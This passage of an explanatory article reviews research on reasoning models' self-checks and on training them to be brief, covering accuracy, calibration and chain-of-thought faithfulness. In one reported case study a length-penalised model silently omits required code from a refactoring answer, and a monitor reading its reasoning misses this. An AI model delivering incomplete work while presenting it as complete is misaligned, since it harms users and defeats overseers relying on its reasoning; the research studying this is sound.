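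Further reasoning can also do damage. For *Thinking Past the Answer*, published in June 2026, researchers forced an answer after every step and counted the rollouts in which some early answer was right but the final one was wrong. They tested two text-only models:

| Model and problems | Final answer right | Right at some point | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
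| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Luck inflates the GPQA figures. Each question has four options, so ten independent random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time, and the models took well over 100 steps on average. A model's successive answers are far from independent, but a model that switches between options can still give the right one at some point without a good reason for choosing it.

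Lucky guesses can't explain much of the loss of right answers on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, although that set is small. The paper also tested models that reason about images, and they lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). If guessing were the main cause, the opposite would be more likely. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though by its own explanation herring would increase.

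The "right at some point" column shows what perfect stopping would achieve, but perfect stopping requires the answer key. Stopping the image models after five steps without a change of answer doesn't require the key, but it was less accurate than letting them finish. Average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of rollouts that lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. In some of these rollouts, the model had probably switched from a right answer to a wrong one and would have switched back if it had continued.

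Kang and colleagues counted only answers that the models wrote unprompted. By that measure, continuing after the first answer raised each of the eight models' average accuracy over the five problem sets, though accuracy sometimes fell on individual sets. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on AMC, an American high-school contest.

### What the rechecks repair

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what models corrected when they checked their answers. DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

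These results are less favorable to checking than those of Kang and colleagues, who found that a later version of R1 improved from 95.2% to 98.4% on MATH-500 after its first answer. The newer version may be better at checking. Some of its gain may also come from formatting, because a grader will record a correction if it rejects an answer written one way and then accepts the same answer written another way.

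Chen, Wu and colleagues argue that most of these checks are shallow, with the model repeating its earlier reasoning and rarely examining why it might be wrong. To test this, they took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut off the reasoning just after that answer. They then prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy, and gave it examples of how to do so. It reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

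The models could repair many errors that their usual checks had missed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deeper reflection, because a plain second attempt would also have succeeded some of the time. It also doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong, because every case began with a wrong answer. The researchers found more effective self-monitoring in the newer MiniMax-M2, which suggests that results from R1 and QwQ may not describe later models well.

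### Steps that don't affect the answer

A check can also be correct and have no influence on what the model does next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They then made the model answer at once and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

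score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing the step moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

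A check may be useful even if it scores low when the earlier steps are intact, because a check that agrees with working that already supports the right answer should make little difference. The second test is more revealing because the earlier working contains errors while the check has the right numbers. In some cases, the model didn't use the correct check and gave a wrong answer. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it rely more on the check, it recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, which shows that the check contained information the model could have used.

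This is better evidence of empty checking than a count of unchanged answers. But the test is artificial, because the altered text contains contradictions that the model didn't write. The model also has to answer immediately, so it can't work out which of two conflicting results is right.

### Why models recheck easy problems

Models often recheck most where they make the fewest mistakes. Of the eight models Kang and colleagues studied, six stated more answers per rollout on MATH-500 than on the much harder AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 answers on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. In all four models Long and colleagues studied, the share of reflective steps was also highest on MATH-500.

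In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a set of problems that a model already solved on every attempt when training began. Such problems provide no training signal in GRPO, so they should not have made the model's responses longer. Yet its responses to them got longer during both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked solutions, as did its responses to problems outside the training set.

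Words such as "wait" and "however" also became more common during reinforcement learning. They increased most on hard problems, where a second look or a new approach is more likely to help, but also on easy ones. Wu and colleagues call the growth on easy problems "length shift". They argue that because one model handles every problem, a habit it learns on hard problems carries over to easy ones. Rewarding only correctness does not prevent this.

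The explanation fits the way GRPO works, but the evidence for it is correlational. A stronger test would be to train one copy of the model only on easy problems and another only on hard ones, then compare their responses to the same easy questions.

Counting rechecks also exaggerates the mismatch, because easy answers are quick to recheck. Qwen3-8B rechecked its answers more often on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2025, but it used fewer tokens after its first answer (2,345 versus 3,705).

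### Checks in training data

Even a recheck that doesn't change the answer may be useful in training data. Kang and colleagues took chains of thought that stated the right answer more than six times and made six shortened versions of each, ending after the first through the sixth answer. The original model then wrote a final response for each version. The six resulting training sets had 28 million tokens each. The set with the shortest chains had 6,754 problems, and the set with the longest had 3,405.

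The researchers used these sets to fine-tune Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small models that didn't yet produce long reasoning. When Qwen3-8B wrote the chains, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on six answers per chain than after training on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecks often solve the problem in a different way, so the model learns from a wider range of methods.

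The training did little to teach the models to correct themselves. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training examples that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, the resulting models' next answer was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, with no clear improvement as the share rose.

They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller one gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later corrections, while the larger one gained 4.6 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning mainly improved both models' first answers. Some of that improvement could have come from catching more mistakes before answering, which this comparison doesn't measure.

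Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about training data. They removed verification steps from worked solutions, then fine-tuned two small reasoning models on what was left:

| Training data | Llama-8B accuracy | Qwen-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| Some verification removed, three settings | 53.6% to 57.1% | 57.3% to 59.0% |
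| All verification removed | 62.9% | 63.0% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points when the researchers removed all the verification steps, but fell to about 40% when they instead removed all the steps that derive the solution.

There are reasons to be cautious about the gain. Removing only some of the verification lowered the Llama model's accuracy at all three settings, which is odd if verification steps are harmful in themselves. More than half of that model's gain came from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems, where its score rose from 65% to 80%, or six more correct answers. The same model scored 37.5% on that set at one of the intermediate settings.

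The models trained without verification steps also wrote only 6% to 10% less than those trained on full solutions. Both groups had learned to reason at length before this training, and may well have kept checking. The experiment therefore shows that verification steps can be poor training examples for small models that already reason at length, but not that a model becomes more accurate when it stops checking.

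The two studies may also differ because they started with different models. Kang and colleagues used models that had little experience of long reasoning and could learn new methods from the extra text, while the models Zhao, Yuan and colleagues used already had the habit of long reasoning. The teams also removed different text. Kang and colleagues cut everything after a certain answer, including any alternative solutions.

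### Does "rarely changes the answer" mean "useless"?

Checking can be useful even when it rarely changes the answer. The example check from earlier sections, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93.1%, leaves 951 of 1,000 answers unchanged. A researcher would report that 95% of these checks were confirmatory and only 4% corrective, much like the published figures, but they reduce the number of wrong answers from 100 to 69.

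A gain in accuracy is easier to judge as the share of errors it removes. A rise from 70% to 73%, for example, removes a tenth of the errors. Kang and colleagues found gains of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, which removed between 7% and 19% of the errors in first answers, depending on the model. The share also varies widely between problem sets, as Qwen3-8B's results show. The last column divides the tokens used after the first answer by the gain in accuracy.

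| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Share of errors removed | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 45,000 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 44,000 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 290,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 130,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 920,000 |

Across all eight models, the reasoning after the first answer removed between 29% and 67% of errors on MATH-500 and between 2% and 10% on AIME 2025. Rechecking therefore removed a larger share of errors on easy problems, where it looks most excessive. One likely reason is that errors on easy problems are often slips, which a second pass can catch. On a hard problem, the model may have chosen the wrong approach, and going over the same steps again won't reveal that.

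Some of the measured improvement on MATH-500 probably comes from grading errors. The grading program was wrong about 6% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong only 7.8% of the time. If the program misread a correct first answer and then read a later one correctly, the data would show a correction that never happened.

Kang and colleagues also tested this more directly by training a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as it stated an answer. Token use fell by 29.9% and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the number of wrong answers rose by about a quarter. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector sometimes makes mistakes and may have stopped the model before it had a real answer, but the result still suggests that the later reasoning was of some use.

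Whether the rechecks are worth the tokens they use depends on how much an error matters. The token figures in the table are averages over all the rechecks in a rollout, and the first recheck may well be more useful than the sixth. Long and colleagues cut token use by up to 20.3%, with little or no loss of accuracy, by skipping rechecks of a kind that had seldom found errors before, so at least some of them were unnecessary.

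### What a confirming check is worth

A check that doesn't change the answer can still justify more confidence in it. Someone who tests a smoke alarm every month will nearly always find that it works, and each successful test is a reason to rely on the alarm, but only if a broken alarm would have failed the test.

The same condition applies to a model's rechecks. In the example, 891 of the 951 unchanged answers are right, so confirmation raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 93.7%. The gain is useful because the check corrects 40% of wrong answers. If it corrected only 5% of them and never spoiled a right one, confirmation would raise the chance only to 90.5%, which is almost no reassurance. A single recheck in the small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned corrects wrong answers at close to that 5% rate.

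The most useful measure of a check is how often it detects an error when there is one. Researchers can estimate this by looking at cases where the first answer was wrong or by planting errors.

Extra confidence from a check is also useful only if someone can act on it. If a model states its answer the same way whether or not it has checked, a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether it was checked. The check is more useful if the model reports a conflict it found, or if an agent uses the result to decide whether to take a step it can't undo.

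### Beyond mathematics problems with known answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with one short, known answer. This makes it easy to see whether a check changed the answer, but not whether it helped in other ways. For example, a model might find and fix a mistake in its working and still reach the same answer. That check is counted as confirmatory, even though the correction would help a student reading the solution.

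Almost all the checks are also internal, so many probably repeat the mistake they were meant to find. Their low correction rates are weak evidence of how often an external check, such as running a test or looking up a source, finds an error.

Correction rates for external checks also depend on how often the agent runs them. A programmer who runs the tests after every small edit will see many passes, which lower the correction rate even though each pass narrows down where a later failure could have come from. Hu, Jiang and colleagues' measure of wasted test runs, discussed earlier, avoids this problem because it counts repeated runs instead of passes.

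## What do models trained to be brief stop doing, and what accuracy do they lose?

Training models to be brief mostly makes them backtrack, recheck and try other approaches less often. They use a larger share of the remaining text to work towards the answer. Accuracy sometimes improves, but in the worst case a model lost nearly half of its right answers on one set of problems. The effect depends largely on how much training shortens the reasoning and how much of the original reasoning was unnecessary.

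### Fewer second thoughts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained three reasoning models on 2,470 contest problems with a token cap and no other length term. They tried caps of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and also tightened the cap in stages. They then counted phrases that signal different kinds of reasoning in the MATH-500 answers of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate R1. After training, phrases signaling hesitation and self-correction were much rarer, and those signaling self-verification were slightly rarer. Phrases signaling calculation and inference were slightly more common.

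The researchers also had GPT-4o divide the solutions into phases. After training, the model spent a smaller share of its steps reassessing the solution and exploring alternatives, and a larger share applying theorems and computing. In one printed example, the original model rechecks its work repeatedly, while the trained model checks it once.

Arora and Zanette counted similar words in the MATH-500 answers of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a larger model of the same kind. They took "check" and "verify" as signs of verification, "wait" and "actually" as signs of backtracking, and "alternatively" as a sign of exploration. The table gives averages per answer. A higher α means a stronger length penalty.

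| Model | Verifications | Backtracks | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.60 | 19.14 | 6.33 |
| α = 0.05 | 3.29 | 8.89 | 6.99 |
| α = 0.1 | 3.06 | 9.91 | 5.32 |
| α = 0.2 | 1.53 | 5.56 | 1.43 |
| α = 0.4 | 1.18 | 6.39 | 2.13 |

Shorter answers contain fewer of almost every word, so these counts would have fallen even if the model had verified and backtracked at the same rate. At α = 0.4, verifications fell by 74% and backtracks by 67%, but the answers also got about 57% shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, verifications fell from about 1.1 to 0.7, and backtracks from about 4.7 to 3.7. These rates are rough because the lengths and the word counts come from different versions of the paper. They suggest that most of the fall in both counts came from the shorter text, but that training also made checking rarer relative to length.

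Hou and colleagues had already divided their counts by length and found a much larger drop in hesitation than in verification. Arora and Zanette's rates show the reverse. The two teams used different word lists, models and kinds of length pressure, so it isn't clear which habit length pressure reduces more.

The count per answer still matters because a user who relies on one answer wants to know whether the model checked it at all. If verification words were scattered at random, about 1% of answers would have none at an average of 4.60 per answer, and about 31% would have none at an average of 1.18. Real checks probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more answers with none.

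### Counting "wait" per token

A 2026 project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how a length penalty affects the rate of backtracking. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 mathematics problems, with and without Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which applies only to right answers. They measured backtracking by how often a model wrote "wait" per token, after finding that counting other phrases added little.

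The rate of "wait" fell during training with the length penalty. The longest correct answer to a problem usually had a higher rate than the shortest correct one, so rewarding short answers also discouraged "wait". But on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, the penalised and unpenalised models had about the same rate in responses that followed the hint. Among short responses of equal length, the penalised model wrote "wait" more often.

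These findings can all be true together. Suppose a model answers one easy question and one hard question before and after training with a length penalty:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 400 tokens, 1 "wait" | 150 tokens, 0 "waits" |
| Hard question | 1,600 tokens, 12 "waits" | 400 tokens, 2 "waits" |
| Overall rate per 1,000 tokens | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Rate in the 400-token response | 2.5 | 5.0 |

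After training, the model backtracks less on both questions, but its backtracking rate among 400-token responses is twice what it was before. This is because responses of that length answered the easy question before training and the hard one afterwards. Comparing responses of equal length therefore controls for length but introduces a difference in question difficulty. The MATS researchers suspected an effect of this kind but didn't reach a firm conclusion. It would be better to compare the two models' responses to the same question.

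### A spelling check done by paragraph

The MATS researchers also looked for shortcuts outside mathematics. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model usually recited the text and checked it word by word, and it was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%.

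In half of the wrong attempts, the trained model checked whole paragraphs instead of single words and concluded that there were no errors. Each percentage comes from about 100 attempts, so this shortcut accounts for roughly eight of the 16 failures. The other eight are close to the original model's six failures. The ten-point difference between the models is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. The test also used only one text, and the researchers compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained without the penalty.

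The model started working by paragraph at the beginning of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected how it planned the task as well as when it stopped. When the researchers asked it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. This suggests that the model could still check carefully but had become worse at judging when a task needed it.

### Code with the later methods missing

The project's other case study used a refactoring benchmark for programming assistants. In each task, the model received the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the full program. The researchers ran each task 50 times per model. They trained their most compressed version of Qwen3-4B for 100 steps with α at 0.4, then 60 more with α at 0.6.

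On two tasks, this version did much worse than the original. It usually wrote the standalone function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods after it. Those methods needed no changes, so the model omitted only code it would have copied word for word.

The researchers then reordered the class so that one of the later methods did need an edit, and the model's performance recovered fully. They concluded that it was still doing the essential part of the task and skipping the routine part. That reading is generous because the request was for the full program, and a user who pasted in the incomplete program would lose working code. But the recovery shows that the model hadn't simply lost the ability to write long answers.

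The penalty counted tokens in the final answer as well as in the reasoning, so leaving out copied code would have made a response look more efficient. The chain of thought didn't mention the omission, and another language model asked to look for signs of it there couldn't detect it. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would also have missed it, but comparing the answer with the original class would have exposed it.

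These results come from two tasks and a 4-billion-parameter model, which is a narrow basis for predicting what larger models do. In the same project, ordinary conversation changed little. Another model rated answers to 100 chat requests and found similar levels of confusion, unsupported claims, and missing or excessive information in versions trained with and without the penalty.

### The range of accuracy results

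Reported accuracy losses vary widely. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's shortest previous correct answer to the same problem. They report that three small models tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 gave answers 33% to 59% shorter, with accuracy 2% to 5% lower. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy collapsed when they trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, with a fixed penalty per token.

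Other 2026 papers report methods that shorten reasoning and raise accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) directs the penalty at steps that contribute little to the right answer, and *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also weights its penalty by importance. *ExpThink* (2026) tightens its length target as the model improves.

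| Source | Model and test | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH-500 | −30% | 93.3% to 92.1% |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH-500 | −57% | 93.3% to 83.3% |
| Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME 2024 | −51% | 29.4% to 27.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | −45% | 78.8% to 72.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, three-test average | −49% | 64.1% to 62.2% |
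| Huang and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B, three-test average | −33% | 70.8% to 66.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three-test average | −59% | 42.5% to 41.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | −63% | 53.9% to 35.6% |
| *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Reported range | −11% to −39% | Up 4.3% to 10.0% |
| *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Reported average | −64% | Up 5.7% |
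| *ExpThink* | Several model sizes | Up to −77% | Up |

The figures from Arora and Zanette and from Hou and colleagues date from 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *HAPO* appeared in 2026 but used models of the same generation. The newer gains are encouraging, but a model can become more accurate during this training and still be less accurate than it would have been without the penalty.

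### Compared with what?

As with token caps, gains from reinforcement learning itself can hide what a length penalty costs. Arora and Zanette's results for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on GSM8K include a copy trained without the penalty, which separates the two effects:

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 676 | 76.3% |
| Trained without a penalty | 1,283 | 85.8% |
| Trained with α = 0.1 | 688 | 83.2% |
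| Trained with α = 0.2 | 296 | 79.5% |
| Trained with α = 0.4 | 151 | 68.9% |

Whether the model trained at α = 0.2 gains or loses accuracy depends on the baseline. It uses 56% fewer tokens than the original model and is 3.2 points more accurate, but it is 6.3 points less accurate than the model trained without a penalty.

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of control, a copy of the model trained only for correctness. Their method left DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's average accuracy 1.8 points below the original model's and 3.8 points below the control's. For DeepScaleR, a version of that model already trained with reinforcement learning, the two losses were closer, at 4.5 and 5.3 points.

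The 5.7% gain in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is measured against the original model, so some of it may come from reinforcement learning in general. *ExpThink* also reports beating earlier reinforcement-learning methods for shortening reasoning. That comparison is better evidence for *ExpThink*'s design, because training with those methods could also have improved accuracy.

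### The first cuts cost least

The strength of the penalty has a large effect on accuracy, and its cost rises steeply as answers get shorter. These are Arora and Zanette's results for the 7B model, with average tokens followed by accuracy:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
| No penalty | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
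| α = 0.05 | 943; 92.7% | 3,259; 92.3% | 10,768; 56.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

On MATH-500, raising α from 0 to 0.1 removed 517 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 removed another 1,104 tokens and lowered accuracy by another 8.8 points, nearly seven times as much per token removed. The often-cited fall in backtracks, from 19.14 to 6.39, comes from the strongest setting. Accuracy on the same problems dropped by ten points there, so the result doesn't show that backtracks can be removed without losing accuracy.

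Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in QwQ-32B. Training cut its average reasoning length on AIME 2024 from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they shortened the reasoning further. This fits the idea that training removes repetition first and necessary work later, but neither team tested whether the removed text had been useful.

Training a model to be brief also differs from cutting off its reasoning, because a trained model can reorganise its work to use fewer tokens. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B rose steadily with the amount of reasoning they were allowed, and concluded that truncation can be harmful. When Hou and colleagues forced their models to answer at the same token limit, the trained version of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was more accurate than the original. In one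 example with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original used 453 tokens to understand the problem and ran out before it could correct a mistake. The trained model needed 166 for the same stage and got the answer right.

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, a length penalty sharply reduced the accuracy of a model whose reasoning had little repetition to remove. Xie and colleagues started with a model that used only 78 tokens on an average GSM8K problem, and penalized it 0.005 per token whether its answer was right or wrong. After 30 training steps, its answers averaged 48 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 41.6%. After 50 steps, it averaged 29 tokens and scored 35.6%.

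The model's average reward nonetheless rose from about 0.539 − 78.4 × 0.005 = 0.147 at the start to 0.356 − 29.4 × 0.005 = 0.209 by step 50, because the length penalty fell by more than accuracy did. With 78 tokens, the original model had little room for rechecking, so the training probably removed steps of the calculation itself. This case is therefore stronger evidence that a length penalty can be too large than that checks improve accuracy.

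### Model size and earlier training

Small models don't always lose the most accuracy. With the cap tightened in stages from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens, Hou and colleagues got these averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,355 to 3,574 | 56.8% to 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 to 3,370 | 65.7% to 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 to 4,494 | 85.6% to 82.4% |

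The largest model lost the most accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had only been trained to imitate R1's solutions and could still gain from reinforcement learning, while the other two models had already had reinforcement learning. Earlier training seems to explain these results better than size does. It also explains why so many studies of shorter reasoning report no loss, since models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 are among those tested most often.

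The way Hou and colleagues chose their final models also affects the figures. They picked the version with the shortest outputs whose accuracy on a separate set of contest problems had fallen by no more than a tenth of its original value. A developer who tolerated a smaller drop would have chosen a version with longer outputs and perhaps higher accuracy.

Arora and Zanette used the same reward on two sizes of model, which makes for a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowered accuracy by 16.9 points for the 1.5B model and 11.3 points for the 7B model. But the larger model's error rate rose proportionally more, by a factor of 2.8 compared with 2.2 for the smaller model. All these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest current models respond.

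### Easy and hard problems

A relative length penalty shortens answers to easy problems the most, as developers want. At α = 0.4, DeepSeek-R1-7B used 93% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 25% fewer on the harder AIME 2024. When asked "How much is 1+1?", the original model writes more than a page, while one of the trained versions answers in a few tokens.

The accuracy losses in this experiment were also larger on the easy problems. The model lost about ten points on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 4.4 points on AIME. Its error rate more than doubled on the first two sets but rose by only a tenth on AIME. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that rechecks remove a larger share of errors on easy problems, although a GSM8K answer of 106 tokens has probably lost more than its rechecks.

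When training instead shortens easy and hard answers by similar proportions, accuracy falls more on hard problems. In *HAPO*, DeepScaleR's answers became 34% shorter on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500 and 34% on AIME, and accuracy fell by 3.0, 3.9 and 6.8 points respectively. QwQ-32B used about half as many tokens on all four of Hou and colleagues' problem sets, and lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on AIME. Hard problems therefore seem to need more of their original reasoning, and a penalty that leaves long answers alone protects accuracy on them. But this helps little if the same penalty shortens easy answers so much that the model makes careless mistakes.

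In *HAPO*, Huang and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit this pattern. After training with a length reward, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B used at least 50% fewer tokens at all five MATH-500 difficulty levels, yet its accuracy held steady on the two easiest and rose slightly on the other three. The model had not been through reinforcement learning before, so the gain may again come from that training rather than from the length reward. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 3.0 points in the control without a length reward, compared with 1.9 points with one.

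### Tasks unlike the training problems

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to shorten their reasoning in one subject, such as mathematics, also become less wordy in others. The paper presents this as an advantage because developers don't need to repeat the training for every subject. Its length penalty applies only to problems the model has already mastered, which may make it safer for the habit to carry over to other subjects.

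The spread of brevity to other tasks also carries a risk. During training on mathematics, a model that cuts too much gets the answer wrong and loses reward, so training can correct the mistake. If the training set contains only mathematics, training can't correct the same mistake in spelling or refactoring. The model carries its brevity over to those tasks without having learned how much work they need. The two MATS case studies look like examples of this.

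The effect is milder on unfamiliar benchmarks. After *HAPO* training on mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B wrote 27% fewer tokens on GPQA, and its accuracy fell from 34.3% to 32.3%. On LiveCodeBench it wrote 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 16.8%. These results are weak evidence about whether the model stopped checking its work, because it was already poor at both tasks before the training and not far above guessing on GPQA.

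Xie and colleagues' collapsed model lost proportionally more accuracy on unfamiliar problems. Its score on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, nearly halved, from 15.3% to 8.1%. It lost about a seventh of its correct answers on MultiArith and a sixth on SVAMP, two sets of simple word problems that overlapped its earlier training data. GSM-Hard is also more difficult than these two sets, so the comparison can't show whether difficulty or unfamiliarity caused the larger drop.

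### What an average can hide

An average score can stay level while accuracy falls on the problems where a lost check does the most harm. Under Hou and colleagues' staged caps, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's average score rose 0.6 points, but its AIME score fell 2.3 points while its AMC score rose 2.9.

The distortion is greater when an average counts every problem equally and most of them are easy. Suppose a test has 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and training lowers accuracy on the hard ones from 60% to 50% but raises it on the easy ones from 97% to 98%. The model now gets ten more hard problems wrong and nine more easy ones right. Its overall score falls by only 0.1 points, but users who mostly bring it hard problems will notice the drop in accuracy.

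Huang and colleagues average each benchmark separately, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as the 500 in MATH-500. This makes losses on hard problems more visible, but a few problems can move a score based on only 30. The MATS researchers confirmed that their penalised model had kept its ability by giving it one attempt at each problem on AIME 2025. Two more wrong answers would have lowered that score by almost seven points, so the check could detect a collapse but not a moderate loss.

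Even a separate score for each benchmark shows only the net change. If a model trained with a length penalty solves 20 problems it used to miss and misses 20 it used to solve, its score stays the same. The new successes might come from finishing within the token limit, and the new failures from skipping a check. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's answers from before and after that training, problem by problem, then read the reasoning wherever a right answer became wrong.

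## Does shorter reasoning make models less honest or less safe?

A model that has stopped checking its work may state untested results as firmly as it used to state tested ones, and a shorter chain of thought gives a human reader less to inspect. As a result, the model might give wrong answers confidently, leave out of its reasoning what an answer really rested on, or comply with harmful requests more often. In experiments on small open models, the method used to shorten the reasoning mattered more than its final length, and some methods shortened it a lot with no measurable loss.

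### Confidence without a check

In the earlier example, a check raised accuracy on hard problems from 50% to 69.5%. Suppose a model has learned to output a confidence of about 70% for such answers. If a length penalty removes the check and the stated confidence stays at 70%, it is 20 points too high. The usual training reward won't correct this, because it depends only on the answer. A caveat such as "I haven't checked this" also uses tokens, so a penalty that includes the final answer's length slightly favours leaving it out.

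A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four early reasoning models to state their confidence in each answer. The models often claimed more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. For two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, the researchers also varied the amount of reasoning.

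More reasoning helped calibration when it improved the answers. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and widened the gap. On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. The gap grew by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

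Shorter reasoning could make a model more or less overconfident. Cutting a check that would have fixed the answer makes overconfidence worse, but cutting one that would have repeated the same mistake may reduce it.

The kind of check also affects calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate. A neutral request tended to increase overconfidence. Asking the copy to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

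These models are now old, and changing a model's effort setting is not the same as training it with a length penalty. The MATS project's comparison of chat answers is more direct evidence. It showed no clear rise in unsupported claims, but with a sample of 100 requests, it could easily have missed a modest change.

### The hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought states what the answer depended on. Researchers often test it by giving the model a hint. In a well-known version used by Anthropic, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

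Arora and Zanette measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and reported that it fell as their length penalty got stronger. The MATS researchers largely reproduced this result with the same trained models. But when they asked another language model whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer, faithfulness rose with the penalty for every type of hint.

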